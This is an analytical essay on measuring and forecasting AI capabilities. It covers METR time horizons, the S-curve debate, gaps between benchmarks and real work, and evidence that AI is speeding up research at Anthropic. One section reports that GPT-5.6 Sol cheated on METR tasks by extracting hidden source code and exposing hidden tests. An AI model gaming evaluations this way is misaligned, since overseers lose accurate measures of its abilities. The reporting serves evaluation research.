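The suite has too few long tasks to measure the newest models reliably. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. Only five take 16 hours or more, according to a report on Mythos Preview relayed in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The 95% range for that model's time horizon was 8.5 to 55 hours, and METR now warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable. In a February progress report, METR (2026) had already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR staff member guessed early in 2026 that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, but doubted that the evaluation team could build tasks to measure them.

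METR also timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the length of the rest. It believes 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The lengths of the longest tasks are probably overestimated, because overestimating a task's length makes it more likely to rank among the longest. METR calculates that correcting for this could cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40%, though it stresses how uncertain this is. But METR also ignores people who tried a task and failed, and ErnestScribbler found that counting them would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%.

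Because there is so little data on the longest tasks, results on easy tasks have a surprising influence on the horizon. When METR changed every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better. The occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, so it reached 50% at a longer task length. Without them the curve was steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon but almost doubled the 80% horizon.

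A few tasks can change the result just as much. When METR excluded the tasks it had published, Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from five machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them, and METR found no sign of memorisation, so the high scores are probably genuine.

Until March 2026, METR also mistakenly included a penalty on steep slopes in its fitting procedure, which made every curve too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. The change was small relative to the existing error bars, but the penalty had made recent progress look faster than it was.

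These figures apply to software and research tasks with clear instructions. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where a model must operate a computer by looking at the screen.

### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 cheating became a bigger problem than the shortage of long tasks. METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another it added code to its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

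METR (2026) estimated Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours, with a 95% range of 5 to 40, when it counted such runs as failures, as it normally does. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400. That range is so wide because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. The highest estimate is more than four doublings above the lowest, or about 18 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

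The highest value is the least believable because it counts finding a hidden answer as doing the work. The lowest may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it honestly. METR considered none of the three values robust. It relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and partly on the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks. Sol's results can't count as new evidence for the trend, because METR used the trend to interpret them.

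### The case for a plateau

A run of exponential growth can also be the early part of an S-curve, which rises ever faster at first and then levels off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's own data support this reading about as well. They took the horizons of 15 record-setting models on the original suite, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted the curve

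h = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

where d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set how fast and when the curve rises. Growth is quickest at the inflection point, where the horizon is half the ceiling. The best fit put that point at 6 June 2025, so on this account the slowdown had already begun. Models of that spring and summer had horizons of about 100 minutes on the original suite, which implies a ceiling of a little over three hours.

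The S-curve has a much lower mean squared error than METR's exponential, 27 against 340, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. They chose their curve to minimise errors in minutes, while METR minimised errors in the logarithm of minutes. Measuring errors in minutes gives the latest models the most influence on the fit. Missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes by a tenth adds about 300 to the total squared error, whereas missing GPT-4's 5.4 minutes by half adds only about 7. A curve fitted this way mostly describes the last year of data, and the few points from that year can look like either a straight line or the middle of an S.

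Early data cannot settle the question. Long before the inflection, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the formula reduces to the exponential γe^(δ₂) × e^(δ₁d). The ceiling appears only in the product γe^(δ₂), so a higher ceiling with a later inflection can give the same early curve. The invented series below shows three possible futures, with time measured in doubling times of the exponential.

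| Doubling times elapsed | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 60 | 204 | 506 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 100 | 1 | 4 | 14 | 39 | 72 | 91 |

METR's error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction. With errors that large, a single measurement taken after six doubling times could not distinguish even the lowest curve from the exponential, although that curve would already have reached 39% of its ceiling. METR rejects S-curves partly because small differences in early data produce very different ceilings. That is a good reason to distrust any particular ceiling, including the one Ge and colleagues found, but it isn't evidence that there is no ceiling.

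Ge and colleagues also offer a model in which capability is the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for the training that teaches it to reason step by step. When one technology levels off, the next can keep the total rising, so a series of S-curves can look like a single exponential for years. In their fit, the base-model curve passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning curve would pass its own in June 2026. After that, growth would fade unless developers found another advance as large as reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that this plateau is an assumption of their model rather than a result.

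Newer measurements are strong evidence against the simple S-curve. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the data, reached 289 minutes on the same suite, well above the curve's implied ceiling, although the bottom of its range was 110 minutes. Later models have scores only on the current suite, where GPT-5's horizon is 55% longer than on the old one. Raising the ceiling by 55% would put it at about five hours. METR's main estimate for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, but its lowest alternative estimate is close to five, so that model alone isn't decisive. Mythos Preview is stronger evidence, because even the bottom of its range is 8.5 hours.

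The two-part model has not been tested in the same way. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then falls below it. The horizons for Mythos Preview and Sol both came before that date, so they don't show which forecast is more accurate.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents METR's latest evaluations of public models and the first evidence from the relevant period. The evaluations include new tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some that are more open-ended. Newsroom America reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. This makes a plateau in mid-2026 less likely, but it is not a clean test of the forecast because the new tasks differ from those behind the original data.

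The update also tested models on work that depends on judgement, where they did much worse. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam reports that horizons on real research tasks inside AI companies are far shorter than METR's.

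## Whether gains on tests carry over to real work

METR gives a model a written goal and the files and tools it needs, then uses a program to check whether it succeeded. Ordinary work is rarely set up so clearly. A manager's request may be vague, and the only person who understands the old system may be on holiday. Models that do well under METR's conditions could therefore be much less capable at ordinary work, or could be improving at it more slowly. These two possibilities have very different consequences for forecasts.

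### What tests leave out

METR has acknowledged since it introduced the time horizon that its tasks differ from real ones. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin quotes METR's list of these differences and concludes that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of office workers.

METR scores its tasks automatically, which rules out most work that calls for judgement. No task involves other agents, so a model never has to coordinate or compete. Few tasks require it to economise on a limited resource, and few have a penalty for mistakes, so it can usually try a fix, see it fail and try another. An engineer who did that on a live payment system might charge thousands of customers twice.

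Lee (2026) adds in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that goals often change while people work on a project, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well.

Missing context makes work harder, and it also affects how task length is measured. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR estimated how long each task takes a person who knows the field but not the particular project. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* cites an estimate that an expert who does that kind of work every day may be up to ten times faster. A ten-hour task on METR's scale might then take a company's own engineer as little as one hour.

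Scores are lower on tests that include some of the messiness of real work. On τ-bench, an agent has to talk to a user, operate software and follow a company's rules. VentureBeat, reporting on Stanford's 2026 AI Index, put the top models at 63 to 70% on τ-bench, at a time when agents scored close to 100% on SWE-bench Verified, which doesn't involve talking to a user.

ShellBench, a newer test of everyday personal tasks, gives agents emails, calendars, receipts, outdated information and phishing attempts. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, the best agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta failed more than a third of the time. The top scorer, GPT-6 Astra, passed all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks. On one task, agents overlooked the need to collect a child from school in 79.5% of cases. On another, they recommended duplicate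 or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of cases.

About 10% of the ShellBench attempts that produced broadly the right result still broke a safety requirement. A grader that looked only at the result would have passed them. The scores also depend on the software that connects a model to its tools. One Meta model scored 56% in one program and 38% in another, so better software around the same model may eliminate some of these failures.

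### Research without an answer key

AI research is a useful case because it combines programming, where models are strongest, with decisions that no program can grade. For a report in November, OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026), researchers on the first stage of GPT-6 Astra's training credited people with every central idea, although models had helped carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said their idea started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

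The researchers may be inclined to credit themselves, and one had no confidence that people would stay ahead in ideas for long. But others said that agents still lack "research taste" and produce "AI slop" that people have to review closely before scaling it up.

METR's update of 20 November points in the same direction. The tasks Kinniment and colleagues added include the two judgement tests (designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments) on which models did badly. Newsroom America gives a reason to expect this weakness. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction. Sayash Kapoor, one of the researchers behind the reliability study, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results, but he thought a fuller understanding would take much more work.

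A new employee makes up for missing context by learning on the job. In July 2026, Epoch AI saw little sign of models learning this way on EBR-bench, a test in which they repeatedly play the board game Earthborne Rangers. If the same is true at work, a model will still lack context about the company however many tasks it completes, unless someone writes down what it needs to know. But this is one game, and the result predates GPT-6 Astra.

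Task length is not the main barrier. In MirrorCode, another benchmark, which Epoch AI developed with METR, a model can work alone for weeks to rebuild an existing program from scratch. Some of the programs run to tens of thousands of lines, and the best model scored 56%. The existing program shows what the new one should do, and most long projects have no such reference.

### Developers on their own projects

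The best-known evidence that test scores overstate usefulness is now mainly of historical interest. In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who brought 246 tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR chose at random which tasks they were allowed to use AI on, and they took 19% longer on those tasks. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

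The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The stronger of the two had a time horizon of about an hour. But on work the developers knew very well, using such a model could take more time than it saved, because they had to explain what they wanted, wait, and then check and repair the result.

METR started a larger follow-up that August and reported on it in February 2026. Developers who returned from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took about 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more.

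METR considered these figures unreliable, largely because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. AI would probably have helped most on those tasks, so the trial likely underestimated its benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who signed up. It was also hard to time people who ran several agents at once and did other work while they waited.

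The follow-up can't show how large the speed-up was, but a probable change from slower to faster in less than a year is evidence that some of the progress on benchmarks carried over to real work.

### What OpenAI and Google measured

AI companies can see how well agents do the work their own researchers give them. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported agents' success rates on this work from January to July, grouped by how long each task would probably have taken a person. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI counted only tasks for which it could find a real outcome and left out uncertain cases.

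Unlike METR's, these figures use estimates of human time rather than timed attempts, and they cover whatever tasks researchers chose to delegate that month. Tasks with clear outcomes are probably also easier than average to specify, so the results may overstate the agents' abilities.

OpenAI also found that, over the preceding six months, more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention.

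The November sequel, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), reported that success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* describes the successes as tasks that agents completed without human intervention. By that definition, an agent that needed one sentence of guidance halfway through a day's work would not count as a success, even though its user might find the work very useful.

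Results varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. For broader categories, TechRadar reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. It also reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

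This variation makes the trend harder to interpret. According to Infobae, OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. Suppose an agent's work were split evenly between monitoring runs and writing serving code. At the success rates above, it would succeed 52% of the time. With no change in the agent's ability, that figure would rise to 63% if monitoring grew to 70% of the work, and fall to 41% if monitoring shrank to 30%.

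OpenAI doesn't know how large this effect was, or whether it made progress look faster or slower than it was. The September report noted that researchers were delegating longer, higher-level tasks, which would make progress look slower.

Infobae also reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. Their confidence could be misplaced, since the developers in METR's first trial also believed AI was helping them when it was not.

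### Naam's case for a lower level

Google published a similar chart with Gemini 4 Argon, for a single period. Naam used the two companies' data to estimate the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, and got about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI. He had raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

He compared these with what benchmarks predict. METR's 80% horizon had reached about four hours with Claude Mythos Preview, and among the models METR tested, the horizon doubled with every five extra points on the ECI. Extending this rule to newer models gave predictions of roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which were 33 and 41 times the real figures.

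*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, was further off, overestimating real task lengths more than a hundredfold by Naam's calculation. Its authors have since revised their forecasts, and Naam credits them with warning that benchmark times and real times might differ considerably.

Part of the gap may come from a difference in units. If OpenAI's time estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, its hours are not equivalent to METR's. Converting at ten to one would reduce the gap from 33 times to about three. Naam is right that the gap is larger than tenfold, but ten to one is the top of the range of conversion rates, and nobody has measured the right rate for OpenAI's tasks.

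The conversion matters less to an employer. A company deciding what it can hand to an agent without supervision cares about its own engineers' time, and 16 minutes is a much better guide to that than nine hours.

### Is progress on real work also slower?

Naam also claims that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly from June to October than the benchmarks imply. Only OpenAI's data can support this, since Google has published data for only one period.

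OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. Take the two groups of tasks as lasting 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges, and draw METR's curve through them. In October the odds of success were 0.46/0.54, or 0.85, on the shorter tasks and 0.35/0.65, or 0.54, on the longer ones. Since the longer tasks last twice as long, the slope and the 50% horizon are:

β = ln(0.85 / 0.54) / ln 2 ≈ 0.66, and h = 2.8 × 0.85^(1/0.66) ≈ 2.2 hours

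The same calculation for March gives a steeper slope, about 1.0.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | – |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | – |
| Estimated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| Estimated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

On real research tasks at OpenAI, the length of task that agents can complete with 50% success (their 50% time horizon) has a doubling time close to the four to five months suggested by METR's recent results, but the 80% horizon has hardly grown. Agents got much better at long tasks that they used to fail, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length and left the 80% point almost where it was. The same thing can happen to METR's 80% horizons.

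The 80% estimates are fragile because they extrapolate well beyond the two success rates they are based on. Rounding alone could put the horizon anywhere from 9 to 17 minutes in March and from 12 to 21 in October, so it may not have grown, or it may have doubled. Naam's result is better founded than this one because he worked from OpenAI's monthly figures, but it covers only four months, and researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated during that time.

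Older evidence also counts against a general slowdown on messy work. When METR introduced the time horizon, it rated its longer tasks for messiness. It found that models did worse on the messier tasks, but success rates rose at a similar pace on messier and less messy ones. All of those tasks were scored automatically, so the comparison covers only mildly messy work.

Company records, ShellBench and METR's judgement tests use quite different methods, and together they show that AI systems are less capable on real work than on tests. It is much less certain that their capability on real work is also rising more slowly. There is no clear sign of a slower rise at 50% success, and at 80% there is a plausible sign from only one company.

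The distinction greatly affects forecasts. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the 80% horizon on real work doubled about every four months, as the ECI trend implies, agents would take less than two years to reach the level that benchmarks predict for today. At 19 months per doubling, they would take about eight years.

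## Why capabilities are rising, and whether AI is speeding up its own development

A trend line shows how fast capability has grown but not why, so it is a poor guide to how long the growth will last. Developers have improved their models by using more computing power in training, finding more efficient methods, adding reinforcement learning and letting models compute for longer before they answer. They now also use AI to do part of the research. This could change the pace of progress more than anything else, because a better model may let its developer build the next one sooner.

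### Computing power and more efficient methods

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that training compute for the most advanced models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Companies rarely publish the number for their newest models, so outsiders infer it from what they know about chips and training times.

Revenue helps pay for this growth. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8 times early in 2026. Growth sped up largely because Anthropic, whose revenue had been growing about tenfold a year compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI, came to make up a larger share of the total. Better models bring in revenue, which companies can spend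 on computing power to train still better models. That loop can raise capability quickly even if AI does no research.

More efficient methods let a developer reach the same result with less computing power. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a year of progress has the same effect as multiplying computing power by 2.8, or by 1.8 to 5.3 across the 95% range. The data end before reasoning models appeared.

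The two effects multiply, so a developer who used 4.5 times as much compute, 2.8 times as efficiently, would gain as much as from almost 13 times the compute with the old methods. Combining the low ends of both ranges gives 7 times, and combining the high ends gives 26. On these older figures, better methods account for about two-fifths of the growth, measured in logarithms. *My picture of the present in AI* puts algorithms' share of current progress higher, at perhaps 60 to 80%. The share matters because AI assistance speeds up the search for better methods far more directly than the construction of data centres.

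### Reinforcement learning and longer computation

Nobody outside the companies has a reliable annual growth figure for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning began as a tiny part of the cost of training, which made it cheap to expand. If the first stage of training costs 100 units and reinforcement learning costs 1, increasing reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total from 101 to 110, or about 9%. Once reinforcement learning costs 100 units, another tenfold increase raises the total from 200 to 1,100.

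*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's January figures, predicted for this reason that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The ECI had shown no such slowdown by September, when GPT-6 Astra scored slightly above the trend line.

The philosopher Toby Ord made a more detailed version of the argument in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). From OpenAI's published chart of how its first reasoning model, o1, improved on a mathematics exam, Ord inferred that multiplying the compute for reinforcement learning by 10,000 helped about as much as multiplying the compute for each answer by 100. He also estimated that developers had already expanded reinforcement learning about a millionfold while no more than doubling the total cost of training. A second millionfold expansion would multiply the total cost by about a million, which nobody could afford. His figures assume that methods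 stay the same, and one old model's results on one exam are weak evidence about later models. But he is right that developers could expand reinforcement learning this cheaply only once.

A developer pays to train a model once, but pays for extra computation at the time of use whenever someone asks a question. How fast this input grows each year is also unknown. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who guesses that AI companies use their own models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do.

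### From faster coding to faster progress

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings.

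None of these figures measures how much faster Anthropic's models improve. Coding is one part of research, and Anthropic says Claude can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but is much worse at choosing goals. OpenAI's researchers described a similar division, crediting people with most of the central ideas.

*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering produces only about a 1.15- to 1.2-fold speed-up in overall progress. A simple model with invented shares shows where the rest goes:

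- Engineers and researchers spend 70% of their time on coding and 30% on everything else. If coding becomes s times faster, their total output rises by L = 1 / (0.7/s + 0.3).
- New methods need experiments as well as people, and experiments need chips. With a fixed supply of chips, progress on methods rises by only A = L^0.7. Doubling the output of the staff therefore speeds up this progress by 62%.
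- Better methods account for 70% of overall progress, and growth in compute and data, which AI doesn't speed up here, accounts for 30%. Overall progress is therefore 0.7A + 0.3 times as fast as before.

| Coding speed-up | Staff output | Progress on methods | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 1.36 | 1.24 | 1.17 |
| 4 times | 2.11 | 1.68 | 1.48 |
| 12 times | 2.79 | 2.05 | 1.74 |
| Unlimited | 3.33 | 2.32 | 1.93 |

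Even if coding took no time, overall progress would not quite double in this example, because the other 30% of the staff's work and the shortage of chips would still limit it.

The model is probably too pessimistic in assuming that people keep doing the same mix of work. When coding takes less time, researchers can try ideas that they would once have dropped. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), one Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them.

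Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024 (Kwa, 2026). Using standard economic models, he concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. In the example above, doubled output would make overall progress about 1.4 times as fast. His result assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, which is doubtful when agents write most of it. Others at METR disagree, and although Claude checked the mathematics, no human reviewer did.

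### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Estimates like these work forward from inputs. METR instead looked at how quickly Anthropic's models had improved, then tried to work out why. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes work that ran from 12 August to 29 October. Mowshowitz quotes its list of what the company provided, which included:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models;
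- historical data on the efficiency of Anthropic's methods;
- measures of training compute and spending on AI agents;
- staff numbers, internal surveys and counts of code;
- about 15 interviews with key staff.

Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. According to Brinsa, METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic did not offer them. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to models and free use of them for its research.

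The main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which also covers models the company has never released. METR dated those models from when most Anthropic employees could use them. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before.

Reports of the assessment give several ranges around this result, and they measure different things.

| Estimate | Range | What the range covers |
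|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times, from the AECI | 1.5–2.8 | Statistical uncertainty in each model's score |
| The same data under other assumptions | 1.1–2.9 | Different views of how task difficulty is distributed |
| About 2 times, METR's overall judgement | 1.3–3 | Everything METR saw, including evidence the public can't see |

The middle row deserves more attention than the press gave it. Brinsa notes that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the public benchmark evidence alone is compatible with almost no acceleration. METR also drew on interviews and internal records, so its overall judgement has a higher lower bound. Its team did not agree unanimously on that judgement, which covers only well-specified tasks and compares October 2026 with March 2024 to October 2025.

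Training compute still contributed to progress, but METR was confident that it had not caused the acceleration, because it was not growing any faster than before. METR estimates, subjectively and with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace had doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. In the worked example, an overall speed-up of 1.8 requires AI to make the whole research staff about three times as productive.

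Those other causes probably mattered more at first. METR thinks they played a large role in late 2025, and one interviewee said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. AI was still mostly assisting human researchers, although METR saw signs that it would soon make larger contributions on its own.

### How unreleased models changed the estimate

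Before METR's assessment, the case for an acceleration depended heavily on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had fitted a line through the scores of its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and found a rise of about 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, or about five months of progress at that rate. Claude Opus 4.7, released after Mythos Preview was announced, scored within a point of the line.

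A single strong model can look like a faster trend for a while. Suppose a developer normally gains 14 points a year, and one strong model adds a one-off 6 points at the start. In the first six months the developer gains 13 points instead of 7, so its pace seems to have nearly doubled. But its total gain is 1.4 times the normal amount after a year, and 1.2 times after two years. If its pace had doubled, its total gain would have stayed at twice the normal amount.

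There were good reasons to suspect that the jump in capability at Mythos Preview was a one-off. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's statement that, according to the people involved, the advances behind the model came without significant help from the AI models of the time. The article suggests that more training compute was another likely factor. Mowshowitz never found the one-off explanation convincing, but he accepts that it was valid to read the public models as showing a jump at Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress.

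Later models are evidence against a one-off jump. Its effect on the estimated speed-up should have faded as more models were added, but the estimate rose. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August–September and September–October, respectively. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7 times, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer unreleased models.

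This is a reason to take the acceleration more seriously, but it also means the strongest evidence comes from models that outsiders can't test. In November, someone with only the public record could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic was still improving its models at the old rate.

### Reasons for doubt

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz says the full version is about 100 pages long. METR could disclose that a redaction affected its conclusions but not what the passage contained. It acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement far more than they should on a question this important, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret much of the hidden evidence. ETV Bharat quotes Sam McCandlish defending the redactions on the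 grounds that the details could give other developers "a roadmap" to go faster.

The choice of baseline could also exaggerate the acceleration. METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Suppose a developer would normally gain 14 points a year, but gained only 10 a year during a weak period and 19 a year afterwards. Its new rate is 1.9 times its rate in the weak period, but less than 1.4 times its normal rate. Anthropic may also have gained from adopting methods that its rivals had already shown to work, since OpenAI had introduced reasoning models in September 2024. Catching up in this way would speed up Anthropic's progress without making the frontier advance faster.

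Evidence from other developers fits that explanation fairly well. Epoch AI's trend line for the best released models has been straight since reasoning models appeared, and OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress. Neither comparison is decisive, because Epoch's line leaves out unreleased models and OpenAI may be getting less help from AI than Anthropic is.

Like other indexes, the AECI is biased towards tasks that a computer can grade. METR could not say how far the acceleration extends to broader, less well-defined work. But METR saw evidence that the index had sometimes understated the growth of real-world effects, so the bias may not always skew results in the same direction.

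The least useful numbers are staff estimates of their own productivity. In informal Slack emoji polls in October, Anthropic employees said on average that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. If the whole research staff had become 12 times as productive, overall progress in the worked example would be 4.3 times as fast, well outside METR's range.

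Such answers depend heavily on what people think the question means, as an earlier claim of a fourfold productivity gain shows. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes a fourfold gain to mean that Anthropic would find its AI as valuable as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour without AI, including meetings and thinking. It considers a gain of that size very unlikely. But an employee who finishes one coding task in a quarter of the usual time could honestly report a fourfold gain without meaning that all their work had sped up that much.

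### What Anthropic said before November

METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of surveys in May, when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. It found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, and that the staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about overall risk. METR also thought the argument did not account for the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research before fully automating it.

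Anthropic was more specific in its next risk report, in August. It said AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). According to Brinsa, METR read a private version that was less definite. Its central estimate was a speed-up of just under two times. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

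According to Mowshowitz, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, which is consistent with a figure of 1.9. The successive figures of 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 do not show that the pace itself rose month by month, because the first is a minimum and the other two are averages over many months.

It matters whether the figure is just under or just over two because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. After the November assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, on her reading, Anthropic had crossed the threshold for dramatic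 acceleration.

The uncertainty is too large for anyone to tell 1.97 from 2, so a rule that depends on that difference leaves the company a lot of room to decide when it has crossed the threshold.

### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Even a real doubling would not necessarily lead to further acceleration. Improvements tend to get harder to find, so AI has to keep speeding up research further just to maintain the pace of progress. The table below shows how many months each generation of models takes in an invented example, where the first takes 12 months and each later one requires 1.5 times as much research as the one before.

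| Effect of AI on research speed | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 18 | 27 | 41 |
| Doubles it once | 12 | 9 | 14 | 20 |
| Multiplies it by 1.3 with each generation | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| Multiplies it by 2 with each generation | 12 | 9 | 7 | 5 |

A single doubling brings the second generation forward, but its effect soon wears off. Progress keeps accelerating only if each generation speeds up research by more than the difficulty grows, which here means by more than 1.5 times. The process is then self-sustaining. In the extreme case, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and build their own successors without people.

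The AECI trend alone can't show which row is closest to Anthropic's situation, because it covers only a year of faster growth and other causes were probably important at the start of that year. A better test would compare how much each new model speeds up research with how much harder the next improvement is. METR looked for evidence of that added difficulty and found no sign that bottlenecks in algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this result because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information. Anthropic redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks.

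The finding surprised METR's own researchers, who had thought a marked acceleration unlikely because of diminishing returns and because progress depends on ever more compute. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. When informed forecasters were too cautious about one step, it is reasonable to consider the next step more likely than before, but not to assume that diminishing returns and the need for compute no longer limit progress.

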